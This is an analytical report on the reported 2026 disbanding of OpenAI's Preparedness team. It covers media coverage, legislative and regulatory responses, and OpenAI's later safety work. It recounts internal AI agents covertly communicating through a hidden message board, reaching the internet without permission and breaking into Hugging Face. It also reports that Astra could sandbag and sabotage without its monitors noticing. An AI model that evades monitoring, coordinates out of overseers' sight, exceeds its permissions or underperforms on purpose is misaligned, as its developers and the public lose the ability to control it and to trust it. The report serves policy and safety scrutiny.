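PCW Plus ended by asking who would assess the risks under the new structure, how independently they would do it, and who would have the right to stop a model's development or release if tests showed serious danger. These were the most useful questions in any of these articles, and PCW Plus treated them as more important than the alleged closure itself. OpenAI's denial the next day did not answer the second or third question, so the article remained more relevant than those that treated the closure as settled.

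### Claims that grew in retelling

The news changed most in how certain it sounded. Gagadget wrote that the team had "officially" ceased to exist at the end of July. OpenAI had made no official announcement, and it later denied the claim.

Gagadget's article appeared 39 minutes after iXBT's and followed its structure closely, so either Gagadget reworked iXBT's text or both reworked the same source. iXBT wrote that OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, which was true of a statement from May, months before the reported disbanding. Gagadget presented OpenAI as responding to the disbanding by assuring people that its assessment system would not suffer.

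iXBT had also observed that testing a model is only one layer of protection, and that safety depends on isolating the model, limiting its network access and monitoring it. This was a general point about AI systems. Gagadget presented these measures as OpenAI's own strategy and added another item to the list, shared responsibility for safety in place of a dedicated department. OpenAI did use isolation and monitoring, but neither article shows that it had adopted a strategy of doing without a dedicated team.

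Some outlets also changed the details of how the work was reassigned. According to English-language reports, the Financial Times said that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk. Miranda wrote that OpenAI had divided the responsibilities among "the cybersecurity and biosecurity teams", presenting the risk areas as separate teams. iXBT's subheading added loss of control over AI to the reassigned areas, although its article named only biological and cyber risk.

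IT Home wrote that the work had moved into existing "business teams". The Chinese term, *yewu tuandui*, can mean any operational group, but it can also suggest teams that sell products. The difference is relevant to the central dispute, which is about where within OpenAI the people who judge a model's dangers work.

Engadget referred to "staff cuts". Fischer wrote only of "the cut", which in context could mean the closing of the team. None of the others reported layoffs on the basis of Engadget's phrase.

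The coverage made the team sound more heroic than it was. Canaltech described a team that "contained" an AI rebellion, Gagadget described one that saved the world, and the German headline's "crisis team" sounds like an emergency response group. The team could not block a release. Fischer put "contain" in quotation marks and Gagadget did the same with "evil", so neither expected readers to take the headline quite literally. But a reader who believed these descriptions would think that OpenAI had removed the only safeguard between its models and the public, when the framework, the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee all remained.

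Some reports also made ordinary mistakes. Fischer wrote that Anthropic had hired Dylan Scandinaro in February, but OpenAI had hired him from Anthropic, a mistake that takes only one wrong preposition in Portuguese. CTech called Denise Dresser the chief financial officer, although she was chief revenue officer and CTech described her task as expanding sales to corporate customers. Neither mistake affects the story about the team, but both suggest that the writers worked quickly.

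### Third team or fourth

Gagadget said in its English, German and Spanish headlines that OpenAI had closed its third safety team in two years. Its Ukrainian version gave no count and mentioned no earlier team. TNW also called Preparedness the third safety team closed. IT Home and PCW Plus gave no number, but both named Superalignment and AGI Readiness as earlier cases, implying that Preparedness was the third.

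News media had been covering this series of disbanded safety teams since 2024. *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*, on the website of the Dallas television station NBC DFW, already treated AGI Readiness as the next in the series after Superalignment. A writer who found an article like that in August 2026 only had to add Preparedness to the list.

Mission Alignment was easy to miss because it was small and Platformer's report of its closure did not make it sound like a safety team.

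CTech did include it but left out Superalignment, so Preparedness is also the third by its count. None of the foreign articles that listed earlier teams counted Preparedness as the fourth, a number reached only by combining their lists.

Gagadget said in its titles that the team had ended and that its closure was one of a series. There was solid evidence only for the series. If OpenAI's denial was correct, there was no new closure to add to it.

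### How far the denial travelled

OpenAI sent its denial to particular outlets and did not repeat it in its own post on 18 August, so a news site in Budapest or São Paulo could not link to that post as a source for the denial.

None of the ten foreign articles, as they stood on 17 and 18 August, included OpenAI's denial. This is weak evidence of neglect, since most appeared before OpenAI issued it and any of them may have added a note later. But the way the story had spread made corrections less likely. Writers who checked the Financial Times would have found that it had not withdrawn its report. Those who had relied on Engadget had a better reason to make a change, but would have had to return to a finished article.

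IT Home's article also ran on the site of the Chinese broadcaster Phoenix, with a notice that a user had uploaded it and that Phoenix only provided storage. If IT Home corrected its page, somebody would have to correct the Phoenix copy separately.

Even Engadget's correction was incomplete. In mid-November its page had a new headline about OpenAI's denial, and an update with the denial and an apology. But the paragraphs above the update still gave the original story, including OpenAI's supposed description of "staff cuts".

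### The entry in the OECD's monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that sorts AI news into incidents, which have caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. The monitor's entry on the Preparedness team is dated 16 August and has a summary labelled "AI generated". The OECD warns that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views or those of its members.

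The summary begins with "OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team" and omits that this was a report by the Financial Times, though even the most flatly worded newspaper versions kept that attribution in their text. It includes the hacking of Hugging Face by rogue AI agents but omits that the agents ran on OpenAI's models, which made the incident relevant. It also repeats the connection with the listing.

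The monitor classed the event as a hazard and published its reasoning, which is also machine-written. According to this reasoning, disbanding the team and other safety units removes "dedicated oversight" of catastrophic risks and so makes future harm more likely. The monitor ruled out the label "incident" because nobody had reported actual harm, and "complementary information" because the news showed a significant reduction in safety governance.

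That reasoning depends on what happened to the team, which is disputed. If OpenAI only removed the team's head, as Engadget understood, the case for calling the change a significant reduction is much weaker, and "complementary information" might be the better category. If the Financial Times was right, the classification is defensible, although OpenAI would have moved the oversight to other staff rather than removed it.

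On 9 September, three weeks after the denial, the entry still said that OpenAI had dissolved the team and did not mention that the company disputed this. The mistake matters more in a database than in a news article because people use the monitor to count and compare events. Someone who downloaded a list of hazards from August 2026 would find the reported disbanding listed as an established event. Adding "the Financial Times reported" and a sentence about the denial would have fixed the summary, but somebody would also have had to review the label.

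## Responses from lawmakers and regulators

No US senator or representative is known to have commented publicly on the reported disbanding. Several members of Congress wrote to Sam Altman within a month of the Financial Times' report. Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat in the House, sent him a list of nine unanswered questions on 2 September. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent seven more on 9 September on behalf of Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Both letters are about the Hugging Face incident, and neither mentions the Preparedness team.

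It is harder to tell whether officials in California, Brussels and London responded, because they publish a lot that the news doesn't cover. TNW quoted none of them in its article on the team. The OECD monitor's entry is machine-written, not an official statement.

Blumenthal came closest to addressing the team's reported disbanding. He asked when the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected or failed to carry out any of the committee's recommendations. A full answer would show how effective the board's oversight is, which matters more if the staff below it have lost some independence.

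Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation the same week. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he sent Altman 16 questions about the Hugging Face incident, with answers due on 1 October, and demanded documents on OpenAI's broader internal policies and procedures. Those documents could show who was responsible for catastrophic risk in July and August, even if Hawley wasn't looking for that information. According to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, he complained that OpenAI's leaders had been "reckless" and that the company had withheld important details from its technical report. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed account.

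Lawmakers had taken more interest in OpenAI's internal promises in 2024. That July, after the Superalignment team was closed, Senator Brian Schatz and several colleagues asked the company whether it would honour its pledge of 20% of its computing power for safety research. OpenAI had confirmed closing Superalignment but denied disbanding the Preparedness team, so a senator who asked about the latter risked repeating an inaccurate report. The Hugging Face incident also gave lawmakers a more obvious subject to ask about.

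### Official action on the Hugging Face incident

Congress began to react on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. That day, Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security step in during a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model does something risky that its developer did not intend. Officials could order a company to shut down a model that endangered human life or the economy.

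The bill would also require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Representative Lieu's office. Lieu became the bill's main public advocate. In a CNBC interview on 6 August, he said Congress needed to pass it that year because advanced models were already hacking companies without authorisation.

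The bill applies after control has failed, so it has little to do with how a company organises its model testers. Two other proposals are more relevant. Six House members from both parties wanted developers of the most powerful models to undergo security audits by outside firms accredited by the Commerce Department. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had proposed that the National Security Agency test such models before release. Either proposal would give part of the Preparedness team's job to someone outside OpenAI, so a company's internal reporting lines would matter less.

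On 31 July, about when the Financial Times says OpenAI disbanded the team, the Republican chair of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, Andy Ogles, and its senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez, asked OpenAI for a briefing. They wrote that they were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect its models' activity in real time (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). In early August, 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken the law and instructed it to keep its records, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*. If the Preparedness team ran the test, the instruction would presumably cover the team's records too.

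The most detailed questions came on 10 August, four to six days before the Financial Times' report. Rozen (2026), in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, reported that 29 House Democrats signed a letter to OpenAI, led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, and 22 signed a separate letter to Anthropic. Both groups wanted hearings. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, the second group asked what safety protocols Anthropic had introduced since its models broke into three organisations.

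Representative Casar's office (2026) published the letter to OpenAI, which contains 23 numbered questions and a request for the incident logs. The lawmakers asked when OpenAI first learned of the breach, whether anyone had warned the company, whether the models had disabled or evaded monitoring, and how often in the past year a model used inside OpenAI had exceeded its permissions. In question 11, they asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, "at what capability level, on what date, and by whom". The Preparedness team was responsible for supplying the evidence for that classification, so a complete answer would have shown whether the team did so.

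OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline. Casar called the reply insufficient and listed who had classified the models among the questions it left open. The Financial Times' account and OpenAI's denial had both been published by then, but he did not ask whether those people now worked elsewhere.

The British response is the least detailed. TNW wrote that "Britain's regulator said it was monitoring the problem", but gave no name, date or quotation. Britain has no single AI regulator, so the remark could have come from any of several bodies. It refers to the Hugging Face incident, so it is not evidence of a British position on the Preparedness team.

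| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did | Nearest point to the Preparedness team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Lieu and Moran | Proposed the AI Kill Switch Act | None |
| 23 July | Six House members of both parties | Proposed outside security audits | Outsiders would check the company's work |
| 31 July | Ogles and Ramirez | Asked for a briefing | Monitoring of tests |
| Early August | 15 Republican attorneys general | Told OpenAI to keep records | Records of the incident |
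| 10 August | 29 House Democrats | Sent 23 questions | Two questions on the Preparedness Framework |
| 2 September | Casar | Repeated unanswered questions | Who classified the models |
| 9 September | Blumenthal | Sent seven questions | The board's safety committee |
| 10 September | Hawley | Announced an investigation | Internal policies in general |

ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports two more responses from that September week. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess OpenAI's models. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill, sponsored in the House by Casar, to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

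### Whether OpenAI had crossed its own red lines

The House Democrats' questions about the framework drew on an earlier argument. On 25 July, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that several safety advocates thought the models in the Hugging Face incident had reached the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. If they had, the framework required OpenAI to stop developing them.

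Nathan Calvin of Encode said the unreleased model appeared to him to have met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported the same conclusion. The best counterargument, which Johnson also raised, was that one route to the threshold requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack were serious enough. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI should explain how the threshold worked.

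The incident better fits the other way to meet the threshold, which is a novel attack on a well-defended target by a model given only a general goal. OpenAI's models had a test to solve, and nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. They chose the target and worked out how to get in. It is debatable whether Hugging Face counts as well defended, though its own staff detected the intrusion. The advocates had a reasonable case, but one successful attack does not settle the classification, which the Safety Advisory Group has to make by weighing all the evidence.

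OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. OpenAI's announcement about Astra two weeks later didn't answer the July question, because Astra wasn't involved in the incident.

A second complaint concerned the lower threshold, High. In February OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, without safeguards against a misaligned model used at scale inside the company. Critics said the framework required them. OpenAI replied that it required them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. Johnson argued that this defence no longer worked after July, since the models that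 hacked Hugging Face had reportedly acted on their own for days.

The House Democrats also wrote that OpenAI had admitted in February that it lacked robust tests for long-range autonomy, almost a year after promising to develop them. If a company lacks a good test for an ability, a model's failure to demonstrate it is little reassurance. Building such tests was the Preparedness team's job, so anyone checking whether OpenAI was following its framework had to examine the quality of its tests as well as how its teams were organised.

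### What California's law requires

Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment, not a legal requirement. OpenAI adopted it voluntarily in 2023, but California has since made such commitments enforceable. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to large developers, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes as those with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. OpenAI's revenue is far above that threshold.

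A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out. The law does not require a separate safety team, so OpenAI could lawfully have started without one.

Whether OpenAI could legally disband the team depends on what it had promised. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework does not name the team, so on that text alone OpenAI could divide the staff by subject and stay within the law, provided the required work continued. But OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules, and any duties that document gives the team by name would also count as promises.

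If the document OpenAI published at the end of July names the team, and the Financial Times was right that the team was disbanded, OpenAI would have stopped following the document and would arguably have been in breach until it changed the text. If the team continued, as OpenAI said, there would be no breach, and replacing or removing its head would matter only if the document promised that the team would have one. If the document names no team, a breach would have to come from work that stopped, such as a required test that none of the three subject leaders took on.

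OpenAI might also have had to disclose the change. According to DLA Piper (2025), a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework, a term the law does not define, must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. If OpenAI made such a modification on 31 July, it would have had to publish it by 30 August. The duty applies to the framework, so reassigning staff does not trigger it unless the published description also changes. Changing the level at which OpenAI must stop development would surely be material, but replacing a team's name with three job titles might not be, unless it also changed who could challenge a finding.

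The public would learn little about staffing from SB 53's other reports. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results, the role of outsiders and the other steps it took under its framework. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that a company can include all this in the document that normally accompanies a model. OpenAI could therefore describe Astra's tests in full without saying which group ran them. The law also set up a system for reporting critical safety incidents, such as a dangerous loss of control over a model, to the state's emergency services office, but a change of managers is not such an incident.

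OpenAI's denial carries a legal risk. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) lists false statements about risk and failure to follow one's own framework among the violations California can penalise. Falsely claiming to still have a catastrophic-risk team might fall under the rule on false statements. Such a case would be hard to win, because the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith and OpenAI can argue that three leaders under one head of safety are a team.

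Only California's attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI takes in that much roughly every 13 minutes, based on the annual revenue CTech reported. The law's protection for employees may be more useful. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that covered staff can report violations of SB 53, or substantial dangers to public safety, to the attorney general or federal regulators without retaliation. A tester who thought the reorganisation had broken OpenAI's published rules could take the evidence to the state rather than rely on speaking anonymously to a reporter.

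### What the EU's code asks for

European rules are more specific about who manages AI risks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, the Act's term for severe, large-scale ones. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply, and OpenAI signed it in 2025. Companies may show compliance by other means, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

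Under the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), companies should define who is responsible for these risks at every level. A board committee should oversee risk management. Executives in charge of research and products should be responsible for the risks their activities create. Another executive should support and monitor risk management, including the assessments, and auditors or people in similar roles should check whether it is adequate. This structure resembles the three lines of defence that banks use.

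A company can thus put specialists inside model-building teams and still follow the code if someone separate monitors them. In the arrangement presumed adequate in the chapter, the monitoring executive does not also run research or product development. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, might fit that description. Her manager, Mia Glaese, does not easily fit it, because she has been vice president of research and safety since July. If OpenAI treats Glaese as the responsible executive, it would have to show that its arrangement works equally well. The July merger therefore raises a more serious question under the code than the reported disbanding does.

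Under the chapter, the people with these responsibilities should also have adequate staff, money, information and computing power, and enough independence to judge risks without bias. Splitting up a team of specialists does not by itself breach this, but it might if one subject is left with a leader and no staff. OpenAI has not published how many people work under each of its three research leaders, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to what happened.

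The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows what a company might put in writing. It draws mainly on the European code and partly on SB 53, and has separate headings for responsibilities, resources and risk culture. A company with a framework like that would probably have to revise it after dissolving a team it named. Under the code, the company would send the revision to the Commission's AI Office within days, so the regulator could learn directly of a change that the public had heard about only from a newspaper.

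### The European Commission's questions

The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, around the time OpenAI reportedly disbanded the team. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that the Commission had made its first regulatory move under the Act by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

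By October the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic in particular. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office sent both companies formal requests after finding the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, did not name the companies in her speeches of 9 and 14 October, but she said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

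On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. Its spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies". A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales, or about $1.2 billion on revenue of $40 billion.

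The main legal obstacle to action by the Commission is the AI Act's exemption for research. In October, lawyers doubted that the Commission could act on incidents during testing, while Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption seems less likely to cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, than the unreleased model involved in the same attack.

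None of the reported questions is about the Preparedness team, but an investigation could still extend to the team. If OpenAI cites the code to show that it managed its risks properly, the Commission can ask who held each responsibility when the models escaped and who holds it now.

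## How OpenAI's safety work ran from late August to December 2026

Critics of the reported disbanding predicted weaker, more scattered oversight, while OpenAI expected closer ties between safety and research to improve safety.

Over the next three and a half months, OpenAI explained the Hugging Face incident, released Astra, dismissed three safety researchers and agreed to let outside assessors work inside the company. These events all bear on the two predictions, but OpenAI changed so much that summer that no single event shows what the July change caused.

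### OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident, 26 August

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's technical report on the break-in. OpenAI blamed most of the attack on Internal Model 1, a research model it had never planned to release. The agents running on that model were supposed to work separately, but they communicated by leaving each other files in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages.

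The first note dates from 12 May. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board. The leaders handling the problem did not know the board existed. OpenAI resumed its tests. The agents had a new board by 8 July, and they broke into Hugging Face over the next few days. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July.

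One OpenAI team had seen signs of the message board about six weeks before the break-in. This changes the account that OpenAI staff gave at the Black Hat conference, where, according to Fortune, they described the board as unknown to employees.

One group had the warning and another had to act on it, much as critics feared would happen if the work were divided. The episode supports their view that someone needs to collect warnings from across the company. But it happened before the reported disbanding, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI should have kept the old structure.

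OpenAI promised changes in several areas:

- **Isolation.** It would run risky code in more isolated environments, cut more of its research systems off from the internet, and test the barriers continuously with simulated attacks.
- **Monitoring.** It now required automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The rule covered all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For models like Astra, it covered every use with tools. The tests behind the incident had no such monitoring, and OpenAI estimated that its August system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.
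- **Training.** It would reward models for stopping or asking for help when a task is impossible. Of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, OpenAI's models had never solved 198, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.
- **Escalation.** It would write clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

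The last promise is the most relevant to the argument about the Preparedness team because it concerns who can say no. OpenAI did not include the rules themselves in the post. It listed "OpenAI" as the only author, named no executive responsible for any of the promises, and did not mention the Preparedness team. It did not identify the team that saw the warning in May or the group that ran the tests.

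As a plan, this supports OpenAI's prediction, since most of the measures apply while a model is still in training or testing. Outsiders can't tell from it how independent the people applying the measures are. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day, gave readers one outside check on the facts. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so.

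### The release of Astra, 3 September

OpenAI released Astra four weeks after restricting work on it and two days after concluding that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes abilities that match the first of the framework's two ways a model can reach that level, which is attacking many well-protected systems through unknown flaws without human help.

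OpenAI reported that it had encrypted the stored copies of Astra, limited access to them, and monitored all internal use in which the model worked with tools, with alerts to people who could stop the work. It also tested Astra's alignment before staff could use the model, and a bad result was supposed to block that use. After testing, OpenAI restricted the model for an initial period before making it widely available inside the company as a coding agent. It added similar monitoring for customers whenever they use Astra with tools.

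A test that can block internal use goes further than the Preparedness team's recommendations did. Its value depends on who runs it and who can overrule it, which OpenAI did not specify in the card's safety overview.

In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as they flagged GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, because it had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

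These findings help OpenAI's case. Somebody was still studying sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests), even though OpenAI had named no leader for that work in August. Staff also got an unwelcome finding into a launch document, which is some evidence against the fear that such findings would be suppressed because of colleagues' deadlines.

The critics can point out that OpenAI released Astra anyway, although monitoring was one of the company's main safeguards. OpenAI answered that the worrying results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer security and safety restrictions overall. That is a reasonable argument for release, but an independent evaluator and a product team might disagree about it.

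On 9 September OpenAI revised the card's section on alignment to explain how its test with baited traps, in which Astra had never taken the bait, related to the model's training and to the Hugging Face incident. It added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI deserves some credit for the clarification, but people who decided to use Astra in its first week did not have it.

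OpenAI cited the Preparedness Framework in the card's safety overview and its account of internal use, but did not mention a Preparedness team in either. Shortly before the release, OpenAI had referred to "our preparedness evaluation of Astra" without saying who carried it out. The testing therefore continued under the old name, as both OpenAI and the Financial Times had said it would. Astra's release supports OpenAI's position that the work survived, but is not evidence either way on whether the team did.

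### Three dismissals, reported on 1 October

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three people from its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. A week later, the three published a letter to three bodies with oversight duties at OpenAI, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

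Korbak, Wang and Balesni described their jobs in that letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had studied why models like Astra were harder to monitor, and was METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Balesni tested models for misalignment, also worked on that investigation, and was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models that nobody can monitor. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to train or use. None of them said they were on the Preparedness team.

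OpenAI at first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. On 9 October it said that it had fired them for a "breach of trust" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations.

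The researchers each gave a different explanation. Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. He added that OpenAI said orally, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked IT to remove it, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni believed that all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

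They also denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about concerns over monitoring Astra. Korbak and colleagues argued that the leak had harmed their work on the subject.

More broadly, they claimed that the dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". They said former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. The dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI had good grounds for every one, because staff who don't know which rule their colleagues broke may avoid all contact with outsiders, including contact the company would allow.

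OpenAI's position is also defensible. A company that has just had a serious security breach has to control who sees the details, and an employer often has good reasons not to publish a personnel case. Both sides could be sincere. According to the letter, OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation "in real time", so Korbak may have followed the rules as he understood them while investigators judged him by a stricter reading.

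The evidence for the deterrent effect comes mainly from the three people with the most reason to believe in it, and they quoted no current employees. They did mention that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, so many staff were willing to take a public position on safety before the dismissals. A fair test of the claim would be whether as many would do so afterwards.

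The dismissals somewhat support the critics' case, because safety staff who can lose their jobs abruptly for unexplained reasons are less likely to press an unwelcome finding. A separate team might not have protected them, though, since OpenAI fired two safety researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, while its Superalignment team still existed. The three research leaders for catastrophic risk reported to Saachi Jain. If she was the head of safety who spoke to Korbak, they had a particular reason to want the rules spelled out.

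### Outside assessors, September to December

On 22 October, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards. METR had not checked the fixes. The exercise covered the system up to 21 July, before the reported disbanding, so it supports neither side.

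On 12 September Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for such work, including the principle that the company should have time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, made the case for closer access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argued that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. OpenAI had used much the same reasoning to defend moving safety staff closer to research, but Apollo concluded that outsiders should work close to research too.

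OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the people overseeing them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |
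| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second study, of monitoring, is only provisionally agreed |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Six weeks from early December, unpaid; a fuller assessment planned for early 2027 |

#### What OpenAI can remove or delay

OpenAI can ask for redactions and for time before publication, but the details differ. Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *A Pilot Towards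 Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo Research (2026) called its right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a tighter restriction, under which Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but may not publish results about such models. If Transluce found the same behaviour in a successor to Internal Model 1, which was also used only internally, it could not tell the public, but it would give its full findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee would then at least have evidence from people who do not work for the executives it oversees.

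#### How the access compares with Altman's promise

Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

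That rule would discourage a worried tester from approaching an assessor, especially a few weeks after the dismissals. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that there is no industry standard for this work yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, and he thought the company had chosen credible partners. But he concluded that they did not meet Altman's pledge. He was least impressed by the Goodfire agreement, which looked to him like contract work for OpenAI.

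In October, Korbak and his colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much narrower access. OpenAI kept working with METR. The access was narrower than Altman had promised, but nobody has shown that the dismissals were the reason.

#### Whether assessors could replace an internal check

The agreements could not replace what the Preparedness team did. OpenAI chose alignment and safeguards during training and internal use for the first assessments to cover. None of the four organisations is responsible for deciding, for example, whether a model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon, or for preparing the evidence on such questions for the Safety Advisory Group. They will also be involved for only weeks or months, OpenAI decides what they see, and the published terms do not give them the power to stop a release.

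Both sides of the arrangement have described outside work as an addition to other checks. OpenAI wrote that the independent tests of GPT-5, an earlier model, "supplement" the evaluations under its Preparedness Framework. Transluce wrote that embedded assessments "cannot supplant" other forms of transparency, accountability and oversight.

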